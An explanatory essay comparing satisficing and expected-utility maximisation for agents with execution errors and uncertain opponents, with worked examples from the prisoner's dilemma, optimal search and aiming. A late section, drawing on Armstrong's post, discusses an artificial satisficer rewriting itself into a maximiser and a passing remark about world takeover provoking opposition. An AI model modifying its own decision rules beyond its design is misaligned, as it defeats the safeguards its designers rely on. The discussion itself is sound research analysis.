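# Satisficing and expected-utility maximisation for agents that make execution errors among uncertain teammates and opponents

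## What do the two rules say, and what is execution noise?

Satisficing and expected-utility maximisation are two rules for choosing among options with uncertain results. An expected-utility maximiser averages the values of each option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the option with the highest average. A satisficer sets a standard and takes an option that meets it, even if a better one exists. The economist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in the 1950s as an alternative to expected-utility maximisation.

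The simplest versions of both rules assume that an agent (a person, a firm, an animal, a program) does what it decided to do. Often it doesn't, as when a darts player aims at one part of the board and hits the part next to it. In a game, meaning any situation where each party's result depends partly on what the others do, the agent also has to choose without knowing how the others will behave.

### Expected-utility maximisation

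The utility of an outcome is a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. For an act A with possible outcomes o, the expected utility is

EU(A) = Σ_o P_A(o) × U(o),

where P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* concerns a walker who may or may not take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but burdened with the umbrella is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the maximiser takes it. Now keep the three outcomes in the same order but change their utilities to 4, 2 and 8. Taking the umbrella scores 4, leaving it scores 4.4, and the advice flips. A maximiser therefore has to know how much better one outcome is than another, and not just which is better.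 A walker who only wants to stay dry takes the umbrella in both cases.

The usual defence of the rule is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, an agent ranks gambles as if by expected utility if its preferences meet three conditions. First, the agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never form a cycle. Second, no gamble is infinitely better than another. Third, if the agent likes P at least as much as Q, it still does when the same third gamble is mixed into both in the same proportion. Critics have attacked each condition, but expected utility theory is still the prevailing theory of how to choose means to ends, according to the encyclopedia's later entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

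With noise and other players in the picture, the agent no longer settles the outcome by choosing. Write a for the action it intends, x for the action it executes, y for what the others in fact do, and u(x, y) for the resulting utility. Then

EU(a) = Σ_x Σ_y P(x | a) × P(y) × u(x, y).

The first probability describes the agent's own unreliability, and the second describes its beliefs about the others, including their slips. This form assumes that the others act without seeing x and that their slips are independent of the agent's. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, use the one-player version for darts and baseball pitching. In their model, the executed action is the player's target plus a random perturbation, and the value of a target is its average reward over all the perturbations.

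The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so it doesn't need to know everything, but it does need time to calculate. For that reason, Russell and Subramanian conclude in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that perfectly rational agents do not exist in any nontrivial environment.

### Simon's satisficing

Simon also started from the burden of calculation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that there was no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform the calculations that the classical rules demand. He therefore simplified the scale of values so that an agent marks each outcome 1 for satisfactory or 0 for unsatisfactory. The boundary between the two is the aspiration level, α. In Simon's example, a person selling a house sets α at $15,000.

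The agent then looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, and after that for an action whose possible outcomes all fall inside the set. An action a is acceptable if V(s) ≥ α for every outcome s that it might produce, however probable each outcome is, where V is the payoff. Simon thought chess players choose moves in roughly this way, looking for a move that leads to clearly won positions whatever the opponent replies. From the middle of a game, there are about 10^24 legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each side. In two positions that Simon worked through, the procedure cut the number of lines he had to examine to fewer than 100.

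Simon himself raised the obvious objection that offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible seller prefers the second. He replied that offers may come one at a time, so the seller never has both at once, or that money above the satisfactory price may matter so little to the seller that a two-valued scale is a fair approximation. Each reply is good where its condition holds, but neither helps a seller who has both offers at once and would like the extra $9,000.

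The search can also find several acceptable actions, or none. When there are several, Simon proposed taking the first one found. This determines the choice for a house seller, who receives offers in a definite order, but not for a chess player, because no theory predicts the order in which players examine moves. When there are none, he proposed letting the aspiration level adjust, falling when satisfactory options are hard to find and rising when they are easy to find. The agent can also search for options it had not considered. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) therefore defines the rule by two elements, the aspiration level and the search.

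Simon's appendix shows that a maximiser can use a threshold too. If the seller knows the distribution of offers for every day to come, he can calculate the acceptance price that maximises his expected receipts. On any given day, this price equals what he can expect to get if he doesn't sell that day and sets his later prices optimally. Simon argued that real sellers lack this information. They start high, watch the offers, and adjust. *Rationality within Reason* (1992) distinguishes the two rules by their reason for stopping. The satisficer stops because the offer is good enough, and the optimiser stops because the expected gain from further search no longer covers its cost. Whether this makes satisficing a separate rule is disputed.

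### Four things that go by the name of noise or uncertainty

One example is a relay in a wireless network, a device that passes on data packets for its neighbours. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) covers the first two problems below, and the example extends easily to the other two.

Execution noise makes an agent's executed action differ from its intended one, as when the relay decides to forward a packet but interference destroys it, so that the packet is dropped. Economists call such errors "trembling hands", a phrase that *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) also uses. When there are only two actions, a single number ε can describe the noise. It is the probability that the executed action is the opposite of the intended one, which Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, call the noise level.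 Because the error occurs after the choice, no decision rule can prevent it, and an agent can only allow for it. In some models, a player who means to help may fail to, but nobody helps by accident. The example further on uses the symmetric version, with the same ε in both directions.

Suppose instead that the relay forwards the packet but a neighbour records it as dropped. This is observation noise, because the relay acted as intended but the neighbour's information is wrong. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) allows for a related error, in which observers see an action correctly but assign the wrong reputation to the person who took it.

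The first two are easy to confuse because they look the same in the neighbour's log, but their remedies can differ. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) compares models in which people help those with a good reputation. Failed attempts to help and refusals that observers mistake for help both raise the ratio of benefit to cost that cooperation needs. Punishing wrongdoers at one's own expense is effective against the mistaken observations but not against the failed attempts.

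Estimate error arises before the relay acts. The relay miscalculates how much battery charge forwarding uses, so it picks the wrong action, though it may carry that action out perfectly. The closest concept in the work of Nieves-Rivera and Archibald is decision-making skill, the ability to pick good targets, which they distinguish from execution skill, the ability to hit them. An onlooker sees only where the dart lands, and a bad throw may come from a shaky hand or a poorly chosen target, so the more successful methods estimate both skills together.

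Finally, the relay may not know whether its neighbours return favours, take them and give nothing back, or follow a fixed schedule. This is strategic uncertainty, and it remains even if every device works flawlessly. One model of it, level-k thinking, sorts players by how far ahead they reason. A level-0 player follows some naive strategy without considering anyone else, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on. A player's best response therefore depends on the other player's level, which it is not told.

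Strategic uncertainty can be more or less serious, depending on what the agent knows. Artinger and colleagues distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where the possibilities are known but their probabilities are not, and from uncertainty in the strict sense, where even the list of possibilities is incomplete. For beliefs about other players, P(y) in the formula has a firm basis under risk and is the agent's guess under ambiguity. Under strict uncertainty, the sum may leave out the strategy the other player is actually using.

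### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Maximin is the cautious rule of choosing the action whose worst possible payoff is highest. A setting is cooperative if the players all want the same outcomes, as teammates with a shared score do, and competitive if one side's gain is the other's loss. Most settings are a mix of the two.

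The standard mixed case is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and the agent's payoffs are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Agent defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The partner faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed. Whatever the partner does, the agent gets more by defecting, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Defection is also the maximin choice, because its worst payoff is 1 and cooperation's is 0. Yet both players would get more if both cooperated than if both defected.

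Now let each player's action flip with probability ε = 0.1, independently of the other's, and suppose the partner intends to cooperate. All four results are possible whatever the agent intends:

| Executed actions (agent, partner) | Agent's payoff | Probability if agent intends to cooperate | Probability if agent intends to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
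| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The expected payoff is 2.89 for intending to cooperate and 4.41 for intending to defect, so the maximiser defects. If p is the chance that the partner actually cooperates, intending to defect is better by (1 − 2ε)(1 + p), which is positive for every p as long as ε is below one half. Execution noise below that level shrinks the advantage of defecting without reversing it, and strategic uncertainty doesn't change the maximiser's choice in this one-round game.

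A satisficer who wants a payoff of at least 3, by contrast, is indifferent between intending to cooperate and intending to defect. It gets 3 or more exactly when the partner actually cooperates, which its own action does not influence, so its chance of success is 0.9 either way. Changing p or ε does not break the tie, but changing the aspiration level can. A satisficer who would settle for 1 succeeds with probability 0.99 if it intends to defect and 0.91 if it intends to cooperate. For one who insists on 5, the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.09. Low and high aspirations therefore both favour defection, while those above 1 and up to 3 leave the choice open. No aspiration level makes cooperation the better choice in a single round, though repeated play can change that.

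In these figures, satisficing depends on the probability of reaching α. Simon's 1955 rule is stricter because it requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory. With execution noise, either intended action can end in a payoff of 0, so neither satisfies the rule at any aspiration level above 0. Maximin also fails to separate the two actions if it counts every slip as a possible outcome, since both worst cases are then 0. Simon's 1953 draft, also called *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, includes a looser version that requires only the expected payoff to reach the aspiration level. At α = 3, defection meets this requirement and cooperation falls short by 0.11.

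The satisficer could break the tie by tossing a coin, taking whichever action it considered first, or considering the partner's payoff. The partner, who intends to cooperate, can expect 2.89 if the agent also intends to cooperate and 0.41 if the agent intends to defect. Intending to cooperate lowers the agent's own expected payoff by 1.52, so a maximiser whose utilities are these payoffs will intend to defect. The reduction makes no difference under the satisficer's rule, because its chance of getting at least 3 is 0.9 either way.

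## Is satisficing a separate rule, and can it be rational?

The satisficer in the prisoner's dilemma judged each action by its chance of yielding at least α, which is only one version of satisficing. In the table below, X_a is the payoff when the agent intends action a. It is random because of execution noise and because the agent can't be sure what the others will do.

| Version | What the agent does | Formula |
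|---|---|---|
| Search rule | Looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets α | Stop at the first t with x_t ≥ α |
| Target-probability rule | Takes the action most likely to yield at least α | Choose the a with the highest Pr(X_a ≥ α) |
| Threshold rule | Treats every action with an expected utility of at least α as acceptable | Accept any a with EU(a) ≥ α |

Whether satisficing is a separate rule depends on the version. The target-probability rule is expected-utility maximisation with an unusual utility function. The search rule gives the same choices as maximisation if the agent sets α correctly. The threshold rule is separate, and most of the dispute about whether satisficing is rational concerns it. Other versions include robust satisficing, which favours the action that tolerates the largest modelling error, and satisficing by rank, which accepts any action near enough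 to the top of the agent's list.

### Stopping a costly search

Suppose that each look at a new option costs c, and that the options' values are independent draws from a distribution the agent knows. Another look is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement on the option in hand exceeds c. The best aspiration level is the one at which the two are equal:

E[max(X − α, 0)] = c.

If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left side equals (1 − α)²/2, so α = 0.8 when each look reduces the payoff by 0.02. The agent then looks at five options on average and accepts one worth 0.9 on average. Subtracting 0.1 for the search leaves a net gain of 0.8. With α = 0.95, the accepted option is worth 0.975 on average, but finding it takes about 20 looks, so the net gain is only 0.575.

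Artinger and colleagues describe such thresholds as a common finding in the theory of optimal search. Their best-known example is the secretary problem, in which candidates appear in random order and an employer can't go back to anyone already rejected. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should interview the first 37% without hiring anyone, then take the first later candidate who beats them all. The aspiration level comes from the sample, so the employer doesn't need to know the distribution. An employer who wants high average quality rather than the very best candidate should sample fewer candidates.

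An agent that doesn't know the distribution can't solve the equation for α, so its search rule is no longer a form of maximisation. An observer couldn't tell this from seeing it accept a single offer.

### Why the target-probability rule is a kind of maximisation

Give every payoff of at least α a utility of 1 and every lower payoff a utility of 0. The expected utility of an action is then

1 × Pr(X_a ≥ α) + 0 × Pr(X_a < α) = Pr(X_a ≥ α),

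which is the quantity that the target-probability rule maximises. The step-shaped utility is Simon's two-valued scale again. According to Artinger and colleagues, the economist Karl Borch was among the first to use a rule of this kind, in a 1968 model of a decision-maker who wants to minimise the probability of bankruptcy.

A step is a crude description of what most people want, since it makes a payoff just above α as good as any larger one. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), whose model the same survey covers, keep an ordinary utility function u and add a bonus μ for reaching the aspiration level and a penalty λ for missing it:

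V(a) = E[u(X_a)] + μ Pr(success) − λ Pr(failure).

This is also expected-utility maximisation. The utility function is u(x) + μ for payoffs that succeed and u(x) − λ for those that fail, so it jumps at α but still rises on both sides.

Another way to smooth the step is to make the target uncertain. A house seller may need enough to buy the next house without yet knowing its price. Call the uncertain target V, assume that it is independent of the payoff, and let F(v) be the probability that V is no higher than v. A payoff of x meets the target with probability F(x), so averaging over the possible payoffs gives

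Pr(X_a ≥ V) = E[F(X_a)].

The agent is therefore maximising expected utility with F as its utility function. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with ε = 0.1 and a partner who intends to cooperate, F(x) is x/5 if the agent's target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 5. The agent then meets its target with probability 2.89/5 = 0.578 if it intends to cooperate and 4.41/5 = 0.882 if it intends to defect. The two actions tied when the target was fixed at 3, but here the agent ranks them as a maximiser of expected payoff would.

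The translation also works in the other direction. Leonard Savage published axioms in 1954 to justify expected utility when the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, showed that the same axioms imply choosing the action most likely to meet an uncertain target. The link is easiest to see for a bounded utility function that rises with the payoff. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it has the shape of a distribution function, so one can treat it as the F of some target. LiCalzi (2009) calls the target-based ranking of gambles "normatively and observationally equivalent" to the expected utility model, so an experimenter who saw only people's choices among gambles could not tell which of the two they were using.

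According to *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, the equivalence holds for a single attribute, such as money, but not for every utility function over several attributes. The formula also requires V to be independent of the payoff. In a contest, the target may be the opponent's score, which the agent's action can raise or lower. F(x) then no longer gives the chance that a score of x wins, but the agent can still maximise expected utility by assigning a utility of 1 to winning and 0 to losing.

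### Why the threshold rule is not maximisation

The threshold rule returns a set of acceptable actions. If three actions have expected utilities of 10, 9.5 and 4 and α is 9, the set contains the first two, and the agent needs another way to choose between them. A maximiser can also face a tie, but only between actions with the same expected utility. The set contains only the maximiser's choice if α is exactly 10, and is empty if α is higher.

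Treating the agent as maximising the smaller of EU(a) and α makes all acceptable actions tie, but it does not turn satisficing into expected-utility maximisation. That quantity is not the expected value of any utility function, and maximising it violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition on mixing gambles. Suppose that gamble P has an expected utility of 20, gamble Q has one of 10, and α is 9. The agent is indifferent between them. If each gamble is replaced with an even chance of that gamble or an outcome with a utility of 0, the expected utilities fall to 10 and 5. Only the mixture with P is now acceptable, so the agent prefers it, even though both gambles were mixed with the same outcome in the same proportion.

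An agent that caps its expected utility can accept long shots that an agent that caps the utility of each outcome would avoid. A comment under Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post about artificial agents, compares the two using a cap of 9. If both are offered a 10^−100 chance of getting 10^101 paperclips, each worth 1, the expected utility without a cap is 10, so the gamble meets the first agent's threshold of 9. The second agent values the gamble at only 9 × 10^−100 and prefers nine paperclips for certain. This second agent is an ordinary maximiser with a bounded utility function, and people who expect a satisficer to be cautious may well have it in mind.

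### An aspiration level that moves

Simon proposed lowering the aspiration level α when the agent finds nothing acceptable. If α starts at α_0 and falls by δ after each fixed period without success, it is α_0 − kδ after k such periods.

Artinger and colleagues summarise research by Artinger and Gigerenzer (2016), which found that used-car dealers price this way. Nearly all the dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. They held each price for less time in areas with more people and more competing dealers. The rule also explains why two almost identical cars at the same dealership can have different prices when one has been there longer.

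Once α changes over time, no single utility function over payoffs describes the agent, because the same $9,000 offer counts as a failure in March and a success in May. One could still call the dealer a maximiser by letting the utility of an offer depend on everything that happened before it, but with that much freedom almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. In a game where α follows the agent's past payoffs, a partner who treats the agent well or badly today also changes what the agent will accept tomorrow.

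### Two research traditions

Artinger and colleagues surveyed more than 60 years of research on satisficing and found two largely separate traditions. One studies decisions under risk, where all the probabilities are known. An agent can then work out the best option, so a rule that ignores differences above the aspiration level α can equal that option but never beat it. Researchers in this tradition treat satisficing as a mistake or, in models of search, derive the aspiration level by optimisation.

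The other tradition studies decisions where nobody can identify the best option, because the list of possible outcomes is incomplete or the calculation is too long. Finding the shortest route through 50 cities is an example of the second problem, since there are more than 10^62 possible routes. Researchers in this tradition compare rules with each other rather than with the optimum, usually by testing the rules' predictions on data not used to fit them.

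Simple rules often predict better than complex models. Marketing managers commonly predict that a customer will buy again if the last purchase was within a set number of days, and otherwise not. In tests on 60 datasets from many fields, this rule was the best single strategy for predicting future events. It beat logistic regression and random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, even though both used more information. Another rule, which counts the good and bad attributes of new ventures and compares the counts with thresholds, classified 83% of the ventures correctly, against 79% for a linear model.

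The survey explains such results by splitting the average squared error of a prediction into parts:

error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise.

Bias is the systematic error of a model that has the wrong form. Variance measures how much the model's predictions change from one training sample to another. Under known risk, there is nothing to estimate, so variance is zero and a simplification can only add bias. When the agent has to learn from limited data, a simple rule requires fewer estimates, and the reduction in variance may outweigh the added bias. This advantage should shrink as data accumulate. In a comparison by Şimşek and Buckmann (2015) on 63 datasets, simple rules did well with little training data but lost their advantage as the samples grew.

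Most of this evidence supports simple predictions, and it doesn't show that an agent should accept the first good-enough action. The rule about recent purchases is classed as satisficing in the survey because its cut-off in days works as an aspiration level. But a maximiser could use the same rule to forecast which customers will return, then pick the mailing list with the highest expected profit. The tests are evidence against complicated estimation from small samples, which a maximiser can avoid.

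One study in the survey, Witt (1986), is closer to the problem of choosing among competitors. It compared three kinds of firm in a market over many periods: firms that maximised expected profit, firms that satisficed when setting prices, and firms that used simple reinforcement learning, repeating actions that had worked. Which kind survived depended strongly on the starting conditions, and the maximisers did not dominate.

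### Taking the worse of two offers

Uncertainty about which option is best partly excuses satisficing. Philosophers have mostly argued about cases without that uncertainty, where the agent knows that one option is better, could have it with no extra sacrifice, and chooses the other.

Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, uses Simon's house sale to pose a dilemma. A seller may reasonably accept $150,000 even though she expects that holding out would bring more, but not when the same buyer also offers $160,000. If being good enough justified accepting $150,000 in the first case, it would also justify accepting it in the second.

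So the justification must come from something else, such as the anxiety of keeping the house on the market. A seller who takes that into account may be maximising after all, because she accepts less money in exchange for peace of mind and a free weekend. Tenenbaum calls this being a local satisficer and a global maximiser. Anyone who wants satisficing to be a rival theory therefore faces a dilemma, because a general permission to take anything above the bar is implausible, and maximisers can endorse a permission limited to special circumstances.

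*We Are Optimizers*, a philosophy paper that defends maximising, describes a case with no practical reason to accept less than the best offer. A seller named Moe has five offers, each 20% higher than the one before. All stay open, he loses nothing by waiting, and he cares only about the price. If he takes the fourth offer, he needs a reason for preferring it to the third. The only reason available is that it is higher, and by that standard he should take the fifth.

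This objection applies to the threshold rule. It also applies to the target-probability rule with a fixed α, because both offers in Tenenbaum's example are certain to meet a target of $150,000. It doesn't apply to the search rule, under which the agent chooses between a current offer and an uncertain later one. In several search experiments that Artinger and colleagues review, participants stopped before they had seen everything but generally took the best option they had seen, which suggests that people distinguish between stopping a search early and choosing a worse option from those already found.

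The objection can apply in the prisoner's dilemma, where a satisficer with α = 3 may intend to cooperate even though this lowers its expected payoff by 1.52 and saves it no effort. The agent is in Moe's position if the payoffs include everything that matters to it. But if it also cares about its partner, the payoffs are not its utilities, and cooperating may maximise its expected utility.

### Defences by Slote, Schmidtz and Tenenbaum

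In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Slote defended satisficing in cases where a better option is freely available, arguing that a person may value moderation and so be content with less than the most. *We Are Optimizers* reports his view that such a choice can be rational even without an objective justification, because what counts as a justification depends on what the person believes. The paper objects that any choice would be rational by this standard, including that of someone who is going blind from overwork but will settle only for the greatest possible wealth.

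The paper's other reply, which applies to defences of this kind in general, is stronger. If moderation is valuable, the modest option has a value that the larger one lacks. With that value included, the modest option may be the best one available, and if it is, the person who takes it is maximising. Tenenbaum notes that Slote later changed his mind. If the defence had worked, it would have fully supported the threshold rule.

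The same choice can fit both satisficing and maximising, so everyday examples don't settle whether they are separate rules. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes being on holiday on the Italian Riviera and being content to stay there, though she would be happier in Rome. *We Are Optimizers* assigns numbers to her example. With seven days left, staying on the Riviera at 10 units of utility a day is worth 70. Rome is worth 12 a day, but the journey takes a day and its hassle subtracts 2 units, so going there is also worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70. If the journey were slightly more hassle, a maximiser would stay on the Riviera too.

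David Schmidtz's *Rationality within Reason* makes a more modest case, defending satisficing as a strategy for people with limited time and attention. According to Tenenbaum, Schmidtz, like Simon, does not defend satisficing as a rule that is valid apart from its power to maximise. Schmidtz also states the principle behind the objection to Moe, which is that whatever makes an option superior is also a reason to choose it. His defence therefore covers the search rule and other shortcuts that save effort, but not freely choosing the lower offer.

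Tenenbaum tries to show that even an agent with unlimited powers of calculation would sometimes have to satisfice. His example is Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also loves to sing. At any moment, she would rather sing for one more second than go out to train, and one second makes no difference to her marathon. But if she always acts on that preference, she never trains, which she finds unacceptable. Her overall pattern of choices is irrational, even though no single choice to sing for another second is.

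Mary's aims are vague, so there is no greatest amount of singing compatible with the marathon, or at least none she could identify. The most she can aim for is enough singing and enough training. On this view, she succeeds fully if she does enough of both.

A maximiser can reply that each extra second carries a tiny chance of ruining the marathon, and that this chance determines when Mary should stop. The reply works only if she has an exact rate of exchange between singing and running. Tenenbaum denies that rationality requires one, though he grants that an agent with a complete ranking of its options should maximise.

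His argument also doesn't support any of the three formulas as they stand, because he rejects precise thresholds. It comes closest to the threshold rule, applied to a whole course of action and with an imprecise α. In a game where numerical payoffs capture everything the players want, the ranking is complete, and the argument gives them no reason to satisfice.

### Maximising over programs

If satisficing is justified because it saves effort, the agent has to know when the saving is worth it. Working that out takes effort too, and so does working out how long to spend on it. Russell and Subramanian avoid this regress by moving the maximisation from the agent to its designer. A perfectly rational agent has the best possible function f from observations to actions:

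f_opt = argmax_f V(f, **E**).

Here V is the expected utility over the set **E** of environments that the agent might face, and argmax means the f for which V is highest. A bounded-optimal agent has the best program l among those that its machine M can run, a set written L_M:

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, **E**).

Tournament chess illustrates the difference. A program that searched every line to the end would choose the right move but lose on time. A designer seeking bounded optimality looks for the program that scores best under the time limit, whatever moves it makes.

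Russell and Subramanian give a simple example based on a mail sorter, which must choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time within ten seconds, and the result is worth 0 if no procedure has finished by then. Running all three in order has an expected value of 0.25. By the same formula, the middle procedure alone also has an expected value of 0.25, but the slowest and most accurate one has only 0.21 because it so often fails to finish in time.

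A program that stops at the first option above α belongs to L_M. By this standard, it is rational if no other program for the same machine has a higher expected utility. Satisficing can therefore solve a maximisation problem. Russell and Subramanian criticise work on Simon's satisficing for never producing a general method for designing agents. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they left the rest of the agent's design fixed.

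Limits on programs can also change the outcome of a game. When unbounded players play the prisoner's dilemma for a fixed number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium strategy. The paper cites a similar theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are finite automata, simple machines with a limited number of internal states. It shows that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

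Bounded optimality still requires information about the other players, because V averages over environments and, in a game, the environment includes them. A designer who is wrong about how these players are likely to behave will find the program that is best against players who behave differently from the ones the agent faces.

### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

Some programs may be able to rewrite themselves, which raises the question of whether a satisficing program would remain one. Armstrong argues that it has no reason to. Let U be the agent's utility. In general,

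E[U, if a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U, if a satisficer of U exists],

because a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. Turning into a maximiser is therefore one way for a satisficer to reach its aspiration level. If rewriting itself is easy and the alternatives are complicated, it may be the easiest way. Armstrong concludes that, without very well-designed safeguards, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

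Several commenters objected that an agent whose prospects already meet α has no need to change. Armstrong replied that it has no need to stay the same either. Under the threshold rule, the agent may either rewrite itself or carry on as before. The post's title is therefore a little too strong, since the argument shows that the agent is indifferent in this case, not that it wants to become a maximiser.

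A commenter called BruceyB found a case in which the satisficer does have to become a maximiser. Sally, whose aspiration level is 9 paperclips, is about to enter a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to a final round, where she can take 9 paperclips or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her aspiration level. As a maximiser, she would refuse the 9 and get 10, which would raise her expected total to exactly 9, so her only acceptable choice before the toss is to rewrite herself as a maximiser.

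The example assumes that Sally judges each decision separately when she reaches it. If she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, she would choose to refuse the 9 paperclips and would not need to rewrite anything. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would behave like a maximiser anyway in many situations. Another commenter pointed out that the two still differ whenever several strategies meet α, because the satisficer can then apply its original tie-breaking rule.

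Armstrong briefly notes that the inequality can fail if other agents penalise the agent for being a maximiser. This is not rare among teammates and opponents. A partner who expects a maximiser to defect may refuse to work with one, and one commenter suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands because an attempt to take over the world would provoke opposition. The inequality also assumes that the maximiser finds the best decision. On a machine with limited time, a program that searches for the best decision may do worse than one that stops early, as in the mail sorter example.

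### Choosing among acceptable actions

Many of these difficulties arise because the threshold rule doesn't determine which acceptable action to take. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with a rule for making this choice. The user chooses one or more quantities to track and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals. The set can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. For example, a shopper might ask for ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each.

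The simplest case has one quantity and an exact target. For each action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve afterwards. It then picks any action. If the target lies outside that action's range, the agent randomises between it and another action whose range lies on the other side of the target. Suppose the target is 6, the first action can lead to an expected total of at most 4, and the second leads to at least 10. Taking the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 gives an average of 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 10 = 6.

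After each move, the agent sets a new target for the state it has reached. If the old target was halfway between the lowest and highest totals that the action allowed, the new one is halfway between the lowest and highest totals still possible. Some states turn out better than expected and others worse, but their average stays at the original target. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, in *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024), proved that the method achieves any feasible target.

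The freedom to choose among acceptable actions lets the agent apply other criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance of the total low, that resemble a trusted default policy, or that avoid states from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder. They advise against maximising any of these criteria and propose choosing at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. They argue that a random acceptable action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

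An upper limit on acceptable totals answers part of Armstrong's argument. If the acceptable totals stop at 6 and a maximiser would achieve 10, becoming a maximiser is not acceptable. If the set extends to the highest achievable total, the agent starts out as an ordinary satisficer, and maximising is still allowed. Dima and colleagues note that even then, the agent's later aspiration sets can end below the maximum, so it avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

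The guarantee covers only the actions and outcomes in the agent's model, so it doesn't protect against a form of self-modification that the designer left out. It also concerns averages, so a gamble with a small chance of a large payoff can satisfy it unless the agent gives weight to low variance. Execution noise is easy to include, because the model already contains the probability of each result of an intended action. Other players are harder to include, because the method requires the probability of each of their actions, which the agent doesn't have under strategic uncertainty.

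## How should an agent allow for errors in its own actions?

In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a 10% chance of a slip reduced the payoff from defecting but did not change the maximiser's choice. Such errors matter more when an agent can choose among many neighbouring actions and a near miss can greatly reduce the payoff. A steady darts player can aim at a small, high-scoring region, but a less steady one may do better to aim at a larger region with a lower score.

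### Choosing where to aim

A maximiser rates each aim point by the average payoff of all the places where the action might land. *Optimizing motor decision-making through competition with opponents*, a study of reaching movements, gives the standard formula. If g(x) is the payoff for landing at x, and p(x | a) is the probability density of landing there after aiming at a, then

EU(a) = ∫ g(x) p(x | a) dx.

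The study assumes that errors follow a bell curve. The arithmetic is easier if the error is equally likely to take any value between −w and w, because EU(a) is then the average of g between a − w and a + w. A more accurate agent has a smaller w.

Suppose that the agent aims at a point on a line with these payoffs, which are also its utilities:

| Where the action lands | Payoff |
|---|---|
| From −1 up to but not including 0 | −10 |
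| From 0 to 1 | 10 |
| Above 1 and up to 5 | 4 |
| Anywhere else | 0 |

An agent that never missed could aim anywhere from 0 to 1 and get 10. If w = 1 and the agent aims at 0.5, the middle of the best region, it lands between −0.5 and 1.5. A quarter of its actions yield −10, half yield 10 and a quarter yield 4, so the expected payoff is 3.5. If it aims at 1, half its actions yield 10 and half yield 4, so the expected payoff is 7.

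The best aim is 1. Moving the aim slightly to the right adds a thin slice of landing places at the right end of the range and removes an equally thin slice at the left end. This replaces places worth −10 with places worth 4 when the aim is between 0 and 1, but replaces places worth 10 with places worth 4 when the aim is past 1.

For any w of at least 0.5, an aim of w is best, because it covers the whole of the best region without touching the loss region. With w = 2, the agent should therefore aim at 2, outside the region that it most wants to hit. The expected payoffs for several aims are:

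| Aim | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 4.75 |

### What each rule ignores

A satisficer following the target-probability rule with α = 4 and w = 1 accepts every aim from 1 to 4, because each is certain to land between 0 and 5, where the payoff is at least 4. The rule counts all successes equally, so it ranks an aim of 1, with an expected payoff of 7, the same as an aim of 3, which always earns exactly 4.

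A satisficer also treats all failures alike. With α = 10, every aim from 0 to 1 has a one-half chance of success, so a satisficer is indifferent between aiming at 0 and aiming at 1. But a miss loses 10 when the aim is 0 and earns 4 when it is 1, so the expected payoffs are 0 and 7 respectively.

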